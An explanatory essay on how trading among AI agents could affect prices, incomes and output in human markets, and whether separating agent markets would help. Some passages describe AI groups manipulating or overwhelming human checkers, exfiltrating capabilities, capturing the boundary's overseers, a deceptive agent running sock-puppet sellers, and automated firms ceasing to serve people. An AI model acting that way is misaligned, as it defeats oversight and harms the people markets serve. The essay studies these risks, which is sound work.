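# How trading between AI agents affects human markets

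## Agent markets and their boundary with human markets

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including buying and selling, with authority delegated by a person or firm. Agents now buy data, computing time and software tools over the internet, and some also sell them. An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It connects to human markets, where people and ordinary firms trade labour, food, electricity and shares, whenever an agent spends a person's money or a firm buys an agent's work. Researchers have begun to ask how much trade among agents could change prices, incomes and output in human markets, and whether a boundary between the two kinds of market could limit the damage if agent markets fail.

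Each agent trades for an owner, the person or firm that bears its gains and losses. Economists call this party the principal.

### A purchase between two agents

*Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a week-long market among 69 of its employees in December 2025, in which its Claude models did all the buying and selling. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted and at what prices. A separate Claude agent then traded for that employee on the office chat system. In one deal, an agent with up to $100 to spend on a bicycle found another agent asking $75 for a folding bike about ten years old. The buyer's agent offered $55, citing the state of the tires and the latch, and then accepted a counteroffer of $65. Neither agent asked its human for approval. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market and honoured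 the deals from one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The employees were owners because their agents' trades changed how much money they received. Each started with a budget of $100. Anthropic added what the agent had earned, subtracted what it had spent, and paid the employee the balance as a gift card. The employees also bore the consequences of their agents' mistakes, and one ended up with the same snowboard they already owned.

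People can't always tell whose agent they are dealing with. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) describes a British trial in which an AI agent handled an order for nine mini pizzas and requested payment from the customer's bank. The agent belonged to the pizza chain, so it represented the seller. Banks are also deciding who bears the losses. Neely reports that Citi now makes customers who give an outside agent access to their account bear the losses, even after a hack. Google's payment protocol records the information each party saw, but this doesn't help an owner whose agent bought something they never approved, according to *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026).

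*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents without owners, which would hold their own digital wallets, own assets outright and have identities independent of any human operator. Agents in use today generally spend from wallets funded by a person or firm, so their gains and losses still go to people or firms.

Most of what agents buy from one another doesn't have to be handed over in person. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, the most widely deployed payment protocol for such purchases. An agent requests something from a server, such as a page of market data, and the server replies that payment is required and gives its terms. The agent then signs an authorization to transfer a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar). An intermediary submits the authorization to a blockchain and pays the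 processing fee, and the server releases the data.

Hiring another agent for a whole job takes more steps. In the usual sequence, described in *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the hiring agent finds candidates in a registry, agrees on requirements and a price with one of them, and locks the money in escrow. The hired agent delivers the work, an evaluator checks it, and the escrow pays out if the evaluator approves. The buyer can still pay for bad work even if every step works as designed, because the escrow releases the money on approval, regardless of the work's quality.

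One request from an owner can set off a string of such purchases. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a snack bar maker gives an agent $400 to run a social media campaign. The agent buys advertising space, images, music and a script. Mastercard also describes a logistics agent that pays for freight, loading-bay access and temperature data while a shipment is on its way. The same budget pays for the loading bay, which belongs to an ordinary warehouse, and the temperature data, which another agent might well sell.

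It is hard to say how much AI agents already trade with each other. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of them were for less than ten cents (Grigera Naón 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on the same blockchain, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. About 85% of them moved in closed loops or stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Some of those clusters may belong to wallet providers that serve many customers' agents, but a payment within a cluster isn't evidence of trade between separate owners. Payments between independent parties totaled somewhere between $188,000 and $20.3 million. Agents also seem to buy little from ordinary businesses. Neely notes that in one week of autumn 2026, outside agents placed about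 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides, out of roughly 320 million orders and rides in total. For now, then, most claims about large effects on human markets are about what would happen if this trade grew.

### Origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies, which it calls "sandbox economies", by their origin and their permeability. An agent economy may be designed for a purpose, or it may arise spontaneously as people put agents to use. Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy can affect each other. The boundary consists of the rules and technical limits that separate an agent economy from ordinary markets. These could include a ban on exchanging the agents' currency for dollars, or a rule that a human must approve large withdrawals.

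The two dimensions are independent. The simulation in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) is both designed and sealed. Its 100 agents work and trade for weeks, every transaction conserves money, and nothing they earn can leave the simulation. Anthropic also designed its office market, but real goods and gift cards changed hands at the end. Nobody planned the trade over x402 as an economy, and because it uses dollar stablecoins, little separates it from ordinary commerce. A spontaneous agent economy could also end up partly sealed if people and agents found it awkward to deal with each other.

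In this framework, an agent economy that is both spontaneous and fully permeable amounts in practice to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy, as Tomašev and colleagues say. They expect roughly this outcome unless somebody intervenes. They also regard a fully sealed agent economy as useless, because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside it. They favour something in between, with enough insulation to keep instability among agents from spreading quickly to people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes up this aim as a matter of AI safety.

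They call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", and also a collective property that no single actor controls. Both can be true, but the lack of a single controller makes permeability much less controllable. If one platform forbids its users to convert their balances into dollars and a rival allows it, users who want their money out will go to the rival. The strict platform will have reduced its own permeability but done little to change that of agent trade as a whole.

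A single measure of permeability is also too simple, because trades between agents can affect human markets even when no currency crosses the boundary. In one of the paper's examples, two agents want the same holiday accommodation for their users on the same date. One gives way in return for the agents' own currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. No ordinary money passes between the agents, but only one user gets the room, and the hotel may now face one bidder instead of two. Blocking all conversion between the agents' currency and ordinary money would not change either result.

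It is more useful to ask through which channels activity in an agent economy changes prices, incomes or output in human markets. A rule may close one channel completely and leave the others unchanged.

### An invented market

Suppose the agents in one market, the report market, write research reports for firms. A furniture chain pays $300 for a forecast of timber prices to an agent owned by a small research company. To produce the forecast, the writing agent buys shipping data from another agent for 40 credits and pays a programming agent 25 credits for code to analyse the data. Credits are the market's own currency. Owners buy them with dollars from the market's operator and can convert some of them back into dollars on terms the operator sets. The writing agent also rents processors from a commercial cloud company, which charges in dollars and rents the same machines to hospitals and universities.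 Only the trades in credits fall inside the agent market's boundary.

Agent markets affect human markets most plainly through payments that cross the boundary between them. The furniture chain pays $300 into the agent market, rent goes out to the cloud company, and the research company withdraws any remaining profit. After a bad month, the owner of the data agent has less to withdraw. Each payment leaves a record, and the operator could in principle cap, tax or delay it.

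Prices can also change because buyers in both markets want the same thing. If orders for reports double and the agents rent twice as many processors, the cloud company may raise its hourly rate, and a university laboratory that has never dealt with an agent then pays more for its own work. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a cost or benefit that reaches a third party through a price. Stopping the conversion of credits into dollars would not help the laboratory. It also wouldn't help much if the operator bought its own machines and charged the agents for them in credits, because it would still buy machines and electricity from the same suppliers as everyone else.

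Information can cross between the two markets without any payment. For example, if the price of shipping data for a port jumps from 40 credits to 90, a timber trader who can see the price list may guess that something has gone wrong at the port and buy timber. The price of timber then rises, although no credits have left the report market and the trader has bought nothing there. If the guess is right, timber buyers learn of a shortage sooner than they otherwise would. But the data price may have jumped only because two badly configured agents bid against each other, in which case the trader has bought timber on a false signal.

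In the report market, as in a real one, the channels would be these:

- Owners convert agent balances into ordinary money, which they then spend or invest.
- Traders practise arbitrage, buying a dataset where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear, which pulls the prices inside and outside together.
- People, lenders and automated contracts outside act on prices that agents have set, sometimes through a price feed, a service that reports a price from one market to users in another.
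- An owner whose agents have made or lost a great deal changes their own spending, or sells other assets to cover the loss.
- Agents use the same processors and the same electricity supply as everyone else, and heavy use can raise the price for all.
- Agents that sell finished work to firms take customers from human producers or push them to charge less.

### Trade between agents and AI in general

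AI affects computing power, electricity and competition with human producers whether or not agents trade with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from that trade. The research company could have used a single AI system that gathered its own data, wrote its own code and produced the same forecast for the same $300. A human analyst who used to supply the furniture chain would still have lost the customer, without any trade between agents, so that loss is an effect of AI in general.

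The effects of agent trade are the differences between the world as it is and a world where AI systems are just as capable and available but cannot trade with each other. If the research company charges $300 for a forecast because its agent can buy data and code cheaply, but would have to charge $400 if its system worked unaided, then the business that analysts lose because of that $100 difference is an effect of agent trade.

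There is some reason to expect such a difference. Tomašev and colleagues imagine chains in which one agent answers a user with help from a second, which has drawn on a third, and payment passes back along the chain according to what each contributed. Such markets hardly exist yet, but the prediction is that agents in them would tend to specialise in what they do best, as people and firms do, and that the work would get cheaper or better.

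The two kinds of effect are easy to confuse. The same paper treats the displacement of human jobs as perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable agent economy. But the displacement it describes comes from AI taking over tasks in accounting, paralegal work, software development and customer service, which requires no trade between agents. Sealing off the agent economy would leave most of that displacement in place as long as firms could use AI systems directly.

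*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that public news of what AI agents can do appears to draw attention across the market and to change some firms' share prices solely by changing investors' expectations. These investors are responding to AI's capabilities and would do so even if agents never traded with each other, whereas the timber trader responds to a price that exists only because agents trade.

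The comparison is sometimes hard to make. Cheap data and code from other agents may lead a firm to use AI where it would otherwise have used none, and then all of that firm's demand for processors is in some sense a result of agent trade. But trade can also save computing power, because an agent that buys a finished dataset for 40 credits does not build the same dataset again. The report market might therefore need fewer processors per report than isolated systems would. Whether trade raised or lowered the laboratory's bill would depend on how many more reports firms bought once reports became cheaper.

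## The case for separating agent markets from human ones

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give speed as their first reason for insulating agent markets. An AI system can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so "real-time human oversight will often be impossible", and people have to set limits on agent trade before it begins. In the report market, two badly configured agents could bid up the price of shipping data in under a second. By the time the operator's staff read the alert, the agents might have spent all the credits their owners had given them.

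Tomašev and colleagues fear that such a failure would spread, so that "a crisis in the sandbox sparks a crisis in the real economy". They point to the 2010 flash crash in shares, which high-frequency trading algorithms much simpler than AI agents probably caused. They also worry that connecting the markets would let fraud between agents take money from real people, when a sealed market would have contained the harm.

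They expect the pace of trading to increase, because if most people have an assistant that negotiates for them, each person will want one that bargains faster and more often than other people's. People with more capable agents would tend to get better deals, and because the agents would negotiate so often, small advantages could add up to large differences in wealth.

Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing agent trade into partly isolated markets and giving agents their own currency. The currency would provide "a layer of partial insulation", because agents could trade with each other at any speed in credits while people supervised the much rarer exchanges of credits for dollars. Several specialised currencies might also keep a failure in one network of agents from reaching the others. In high-risk sectors, agents might first have to prove themselves in a sealed market.

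The argument from speed shows that people need to set limits in advance, but not that the limits belong at the boundary. The operator of the report market could cap each agent's bid for a dataset. That would stop the bidding spiral where it began, even if owners could freely convert credits into dollars. A boundary is useful when rules inside the market fail, or when nobody has thought of the right rule.

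Tomašev and colleagues also concede that insulation depends on how much of all economic activity passes through agent markets. If firms came to earn most of their income there, the boundary would protect people less, because a collapse in agent markets would also hurt the firms' staff and suppliers.

### Capability that appears in groups

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues add a reason for containment that doesn't depend on money or prices. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it may instead arrive as a "patchwork" of agents that are each good at different things.

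Their example is a request for a financial analysis. One agent divides the work. Another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into an analysis that none of them could have produced alone. The report market divides its work similarly.

If many such markets joined up, the whole network might be able to do almost anything, even though every agent in it had passed its own safety tests. The network itself would be untested because nobody would have built it on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues think that people might not recognise it at first, and that it could appear suddenly if somebody released a better program for handing out tasks. They conclude that people need to contain the market as well as the individual agents.

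Tomašev and colleagues describe containment much stricter than a separate currency. The agent market would run apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect outside. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in having many agents rather than a single powerful model, because regulators can watch transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a model is hard to inspect.

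They call the main difficulty the leakage problem. The channels that make an agent market useful also make it risky, because "every interaction channel can be seen as a potential vector for capability exfiltration", meaning a way for dangerous abilities to get out. A capable group of agents could also manipulate the human checkers or send them more requests than they could read.

Part of this argument is already out of date. The paper relies on the limits of single models, and reports that most couldn't complete three-hour software tasks. Single models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AGI may well arrive as one model. The argument from cost still holds, because however good the best model becomes, firms have a reason to send each task to the cheapest agent that can do it. But the patchwork hypothesis supports only some kinds of boundary, such as limits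 on network access and on running code. Limiting the conversion of credits into dollars would do very little to address it.

### Markets that people cannot read

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, reaches the idea of separate markets through a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper about financial markets in which people and AI agents trade side by side. He presented it to central bankers at their annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026.

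Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows something that the other side doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is failing. The buyer doesn't know this, but does know what a gearbox is and why it matters, and can ask for an inspection or a warranty. Similarly, two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will next rise or fall, but they mean the same thing by "rise".

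A deeper problem is asymmetric understanding, where one side can predict how the other will respond to events, but the other side's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier says a person understands something, for the purpose of a given question, if no further correct detail about how it works would change their answer. By this standard, doctors understood aspirin for decades before a scientist explained its mechanism in 1971, because the explanation didn't change how they prescribed it.

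Brunnermeier argues that AI agents could come to understand people in this sense, since they learn from a vast written record of how people think and act. People may not be able to understand the agents, because an agent's decision rule may not translate into human concepts. His example is a 2016 match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and saw only later that it had helped win the game.

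A system can be opaque without creating asymmetric understanding. For seventy years doctors didn't know how aspirin worked, but its effects didn't change when they formed a rule of thumb about it, whereas a trading agent might change its behaviour in response to such a rule. The agent must also understand people. If two trading agents can't understand each other, their ignorance is mutual, and Brunnermeier doesn't count this as asymmetric understanding.

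People would learn less from prices if most orders came from AI agents whose rules nobody can describe. A trader who sees the price of timber rise normally infers that somebody has learned of a shortage. Brunnermeier's slides describe this with a function, *f*, that turns all the traders' private information into a price. A trader has to work backwards through *f* to infer that information from the price. Without knowing the agents' rules, people would not know *f*. The agents may have gathered more information than human traders ever did, but people couldn't recover it from the price.

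Markets would also become less stable. When a price falls too far, some traders usually buy, which slows the fall. But people who can't tell why a price has dropped will hesitate to buy. They also risk agents pushing it down further before it recovers.

Brunnermeier therefore proposes separate trading venues, one for slow and simple orders and the other for fast trading dominated by AI. If the agents' venue failed, people could keep trading in their own. He compares the separation to a ship's watertight compartments, and accepts that it would "sacrifice efficiency in normal times in order to arrest cascades in crisis times". A human venue would also keep people in practice. Without one, few people might still know how to trade when they needed to.

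Tomašev and colleagues would keep trade among agents away from ordinary markets, so that a crash among agents doesn't spread to them. Brunnermeier would instead let agents trade the same bonds and shares as people, but preserve a venue where people can trade without them. If traders can buy in one venue and sell in the other, a crash among agents could still move prices in both, but people would have somewhere to trade while the agents' venue was down.

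Brunnermeier presents this as an unlikely outcome worth preparing for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. In his response at the symposium, *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, Rajan asks whether asymmetric understanding would make markets "qualitatively different", given how complicated people and markets already are. He adds that variety in how AI systems are built and trained makes it harder for them to coordinate. Saphir, who covered the symposium for Reuters, reports that central bankers there found the paper useful for framing the question but were more concerned with nearer-term effects of AI.

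Rajan's question is a good one, because most investors can't see the rules that existing trading firms use either, and they manage by learning how prices tend to behave. AI agents would make a difference if they changed their behaviour faster than people could learn it. Brunnermeier's paper doesn't test whether they do, and he lists measuring the gap in understanding as a task for future research.

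### Simulated agent markets

Both cases for separation assume that agents will cause shocks worth containing. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which language models ran five firms selling the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads, and chose a price and an order size each day. About 30 consumers arrived each day, compared the prices of a few firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash closed permanently. If the firms had shared the customers equally, each could have covered its costs by charging about $1.33 per unit.

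The researchers ran the market three times with each model, making 15 firms per model. When each consumer compared three firms, the results were as follows:

| Model running the firms | Bankrupt firms, out of 15 | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and once most had failed, the survivor charged more than three times cost. The GPT firms followed a similar pattern. The Sonnet firms settled on steady prices without being told to.

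More firms failed when consumers did more comparison shopping. When each consumer compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when the researchers had told all five to keep their prices above cost. This is probably because the cheapest firm then takes almost every customer, leaving the others with overheads to pay and almost no sales.

Some of this instability comes from the design of the market. Firms that sell identical products have a strong incentive to undercut each other whether people or AI agents run them, and the experiment had no human-run firms for comparison. It also taxed each firm's cash at 5%, apparently every day. Under the published formula, a firm that sold nothing would go bankrupt in about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Real firms often have longer to correct a mistake, and their owners can intervene. Karten and colleagues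 suspect that real markets would be worse, because their simulation leaves out complications such as differences between products. But these differences usually soften price competition, so real markets could also be more stable.

A companion experiment tested fraud in a market where twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers under different names and replaced any name whose reputation fell too low. It took less than 5% of the revenue when it controlled three sellers, and between 10% and 17% when it controlled nine. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, which also hurts honest sellers.

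Developers may be able to reduce some of the instability through training. When Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep its prices steady, the share of its untrained competitors that survived rose from zero to 68%. These training runs lasted only 32 simulated days, and the competitors never adapted, so the result may not carry over to real markets. Still, if better training or a different choice of model can prevent a crash, separating the markets is only one of several remedies.

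### Learning traders in financial markets

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained trading agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. They rewarded a cautious agent for steady returns relative to risk, a "manipulator" for trading often, and a "herd-follower" for following recent price trends. Each hour, an agent could buy, sell or hold.

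The researchers counted an hour as stressed if an agent lost more than 2% in it. Herd-followers had the most frequent spells of stress, but these were short. Manipulators had the fewest spells, and theirs lasted longest.

These figures measure the agents' own losses, and the study gives no evidence on whether learning agents make markets unstable. The prices came from the historical record, so the agents couldn't move them, and each agent trained alone. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't show how one type of trader affects prices or other traders. The results also come from one training run per set-up and a visual reading of the charts. On two of the three coins, one version of the cautious agent learned not to trade.

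Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, followed this with a mathematical model in which trades do move prices. Agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets its price by a formula and raises it as traders buy. The price change in each period, *r*, is

*r* = *βD* + *η*

where *D* is +1 if the price rose in the last period and −1 if it fell, *β* is the push from traders who respond to that move, and *η* is the effect of news. If *β* is positive, traders follow the herd, and a fall leads to more selling. If *β* is negative, they trade against the last move.

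Suppose traders herd, pushing the price in the direction of its last move, and their push is as large as the effect of a typical piece of news. A fall then has an 84% chance of continuing into the next period, and falls last 6.3 periods on average. If traders push against the last move with the same force, the chance is 16% and falls last 1.2 periods on average. Moves of each size are as common in one market as in the other, and only their order differs, so the two markets are equally volatile and a regulator who watched only volatility couldn't tell them apart.

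The 6.3-period figure counts every fall, however small. Another of Aldridge's simulations counted only falls larger than a typical piece of news would cause, and made the push a little weaker. In that simulation, spells of stress lasted 1.7 periods with herding and 1.04 without it.

Agents that seek profit don't calm this market. They can make money by buying just after a rise and selling to the herd a period later, whereas betting against the herd loses money. In one simulation, 40% of the profit-seeking agents began by trading with the herd. Almost all of the profit-seeking agents ended up doing so, and the average fall lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6. When only 15% began that way, nearly all of them stopped. Dealers who earn a fee for taking the other side of trades shorten the falls, but they all leave at once when too much money is invested in following the trend, and return only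 after much of that money has gone.

Herds have this effect in the model partly because nothing ties the price to an outside market. Traders who could buy the same asset for less elsewhere, or sell it there for more, would push the price back toward the price elsewhere. A boundary that kept these traders out would shield other markets from the agents' swings, but on this model it could also make the agent market less stable by removing one limit on those swings.

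The cryptocurrency data show no clear sign of herding. Over the two years, hourly returns had no statistically significant tendency to continue or reverse. Large falls clustered slightly, but Aldridge attributes this to turbulent periods, when large moves in both directions are more common.

### What would settle the question

None of these simulations is connected to a human market. The bankrupt firms in *Agent Bazaar* have no bank debt or employees, so we can't tell from their failure whether anyone outside the simulation would suffer. The simulations also can't predict which agents people will use. Bankruptcy rates ranged from zero to 87% depending on the model, and the companies behind all three models have since released newer ones. A real market would also include agents with different models, instructions and owners.

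Researchers could fairly cheaply run the *Agent Bazaar* market with people in charge of the firms, then with agents, and then with a mix of both. If people went bankrupt as often as agents did, the market's rules would be at fault, and separating agents from people wouldn't fix the problem.

Evidence from real trade will be harder to get. Most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined may not have been trade between separate owners, so an outsider can't easily tell a collapse in trade from one owner switching off a program. Operators would need to publish, or at least show researchers, which agents share an owner and which model each one uses.

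Researchers could then test for herding by counting how often a price moves in the same direction twice in a row. If herding moved prices a tenth as much as typical news does, Aldridge's formula implies that about 2,700 observations, or less than four months of hourly prices, would be enough to detect it with at most a 5% chance of error. Real markets are sometimes turbulent, which the formula doesn't account for, so the best test would compare periods with many agents to equally turbulent periods with few.

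To learn whether problems in agent markets spread to people outside them, researchers need agent markets that serve real people. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised pilots, such as an agent market that manages a university campus's electricity. The case for separation would be much stronger if agent markets broke down more often, or for longer, than human markets with the same rules, and if those breakdowns caused people outside to pay more, earn less or go without something they needed. It would be weaker if breakdowns became rare as models improved, or if they did little harm to people outside even when the markets weren't separated.

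## Two cases against relying on a boundary

Several economists expect AI agents to trade inside the ordinary economy, and see large gains in letting them. They think the law should regulate whoever trades, as it does with people and companies, instead of creating a separate market for agents. A different objection is that, although agent trade could do harm, currency rules are the wrong place to control it, because agents run on real hardware, belong to real owners and sell to real customers.

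### Gains from cheaper dealing

The case for open trade starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 idea that the cost of using markets shapes how people organise business. To buy something, a firm has to learn prices, negotiate terms, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of the work for almost nothing.

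Suppose the furniture chain is about to order varnish from its usual supplier, and a rival supplier could fill the same order for $200 less. Finding the rival, explaining what the chain needs and agreeing terms would take six hours of staff time at $50 an hour. Switching would cost $300 to save $200, so the chain stays with its usual supplier. If agents for the chain and the rival can do the same work for $5, the chain switches, and the two firms have $195 left to share. The usual supplier also has a new reason to keep its prices down, because its customers can now leave cheaply.

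In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research expect the largest gains in dealings between consumers and businesses. Their example is a taxpayer who hesitates to change tax preparers because she would have to explain her finances again. An assistant agent that already knew her finances could explain them to any number of preparers' agents.

Agents also change bargaining. People settle partly because haggling takes time, but an agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them open for months. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, also expect agents to direct spending toward better-value products. Firms would then have more reason to improve products and less to exploit customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract.

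There are reasons to expect smaller gains than predicted. Many economists thought the internet would wipe out price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't. Sellers may also learn to hide their true prices from agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which an AI "clone" of each person searches an unlimited pool of other clones for a match. If enough different traits matter, even small errors in the clones make the resulting match worse than one found by meeting two people face to face. The gains are therefore most believable for simple goods like varnish or shipping data, and least believable for purchases like a house, where buyers care about dozens of things they can't easily list.

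### What a boundary would forfeit

A boundary brings some of the old costs back. If a person must approve each payment that leaves the agent market, at a cost of $50 in staff time, the varnish deal still goes ahead but saves only $145. Such costs affect small trades most, and a deal that would have saved $40 no longer happens.

Owners could avoid much of the cost by converting money in bulk. One $50 approval for $1,000 of credits would cover 100,000 purchases at a cent each and add 5% to their cost. Purchases between agents inside the market would need no approval. But bulk conversion doesn't help an agent that urgently needs a seller on the other side of the boundary. It also does little for the consumer dealings that Rothschild and colleagues care most about, since people earn and spend ordinary money.

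A boundary also gives power to whoever runs it. Rothschild and colleagues contrast an open "web of agents", where any agent can deal with any other, with "walled gardens", where a large company decides which agents its users' agents may deal with. In March 2025, for example, Meta launched free service agents for businesses, but only people on Meta's own platforms could use them. The owner of a walled garden can screen out fraud and insure users against mistakes, but it can also charge high fees, as app stores do. Tomašev and colleagues also dislike walled gardens and call for open standards, but somebody would still have to run their boundary. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues admit that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, might capture the body that runs it.

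Payment companies also argue against separation, but they have a financial interest because they earn fees on the trade they carry. Visa, which commissioned and funded research on agent payments with the data firm Artemis, wants a system in which nobody has to "rebuild on a separate stack". It expects cards to suit purchases that agents make for people, and stablecoins to suit tiny payments between programs, with many tasks using both. A boundary between the two kinds of payment would split those tasks. That would be inconvenient, but it doesn't show that free movement between the two would be safe.

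According to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026), four startups raised $515 million this year to build internet services for agents, and one of them, Exa, handles 2 billion requests a month. Agents that use these separate search engines and data services can still spend their owners' ordinary money, so the services don't create an economic boundary.

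### Rules that follow the trader

Open trade still needs protection against fraud and mistakes. Suppose the data agent in the report market sells invented shipping figures for 40 credits, and the furniture chain loses $50,000 on timber because of a forecast based on them. A limit on conversion would at most stop the data agent's owner from withdrawing the 40 credits. A liability rule could make the owner pay for the loss, if the chain could identify the owner.

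Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented even for people. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BC, partly to tax them, and firms today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents had no equivalent when Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025, and they consider two ways to create one.

The first proposal is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and the law usually limits an employer's or client's liability to acts within the authority they gave. If an owner tells an agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say what lies outside that authority. Developers might have to share the liability. Shahidi and colleagues note that a 2024 European Union directive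 extends product liability to software and its later updates.

The other way is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with corporations, so that the furniture chain could sue it directly. The agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize. An agent with 500 credits couldn't pay for a $50,000 loss, and neither could a shell company that owned nothing except the agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a partial remedy, making agents deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes work. Some rule like this would be essential for the ownerless agents proposed in *The Agent Economy*, because there would be no owner to register or sue.

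Hadfield and Koh also discuss licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and rules that would confine some agents to approved platforms. Such confinement differs little from a boundary. Tomašev and colleagues want the identity of every agent, including those created by other agents, tied to a verified legal owner before it may enter the market. Both sides therefore support registration and liability, but they disagree about whether these are enough without limits on the movement of money.

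Supporters of separation can reply that liability takes effect after the harm is done and works best when one trader has clearly wronged another, but a crash may have no culprit. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that many firms may run copies of the same agent, which would all make the same mistake at once. If 10,000 of these agents each sold a few shares, the price could collapse even though no owner had broken a rule. In the 2010 flash crash, about $1 trillion of share value disappeared in 15 minutes, too quickly for anyone to go to court.

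Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that cheaper dealing is always good, because if connecting agents to one another cost almost nothing, the network could become complex faster than people could build safeguards. They suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents to slow this down, though they acknowledge drawbacks. Similarly, Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to start charging for actions that used to be free, since cheap agents may flood employers with job applications. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge agents for each page they collect.

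Both sides accept some deliberate friction. A charge on each action suits problems like spam, because senders pay it whichever market they are in. It would do less in a crash, when agents that expect to lose a tenth of their money will pay a tiny tax to sell first. A halt on withdrawals could be more useful then, if the damage spreads through withdrawals.

### Hardware, owners and customers

The second case against relying on a boundary is that much of the damage would bypass it. No single school of thought holds this view, so it has to be pieced together from research on external costs, automation and the long-term risks of AI, most of which doesn't discuss agent currencies.

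In the report market, a ban on converting credits into dollars wouldn't help the university laboratory that needs processors or the human analyst who loses the furniture chain's business. It also wouldn't completely stop the data agent's owner from turning credits into dollars, because the agent could spend its credits on a finished forecast and the owner could sell that forecast to another furniture firm.

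*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI as a whole, gives the strongest long-run form of this argument. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work about 60%. The paper argues that the economy serves people largely because they have money to spend, which most earn by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose out to firms that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

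In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could then become unaffordable for many people even while total output grew. This could happen in ordinary markets with ordinary money, so a limit on converting credits would not prevent it.

The argument is about incentives and depends heavily on who receives the profits. People who own shares in automated firms, or are supported by taxes on those firms, could stay rich. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but expect that people would still lose their say over what the economy produces.

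Most of the scenario, like most job displacement, doesn't require agents to trade with each other. Trade matters more in an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss. In it, automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because the deals go through faster. Eventually they supply all of one another's needs and no longer have any commercial reason to look after people.

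Hadfield and Koh describe a formal model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that ends similarly. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from machines that work properly. The mutants take over, until all economic activity consists of machines making machines and people consume nothing. This happens because buyers can't recognise the mutants, which is a reason to test and identify agents. A separate currency would not solve that problem.

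A boundary might even make a closed loop more likely. If human spending helps keep an economy useful to people, an agent market that rarely had to sell to people would be under less pressure to serve them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets, and taxing the revenue AI generates. But they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more valuable the activity a rule forbids, the more firms gain by evading it. Countries that refused to adopt such rules could also pull ahead of those that did. A boundary around agent trade would face both problems.

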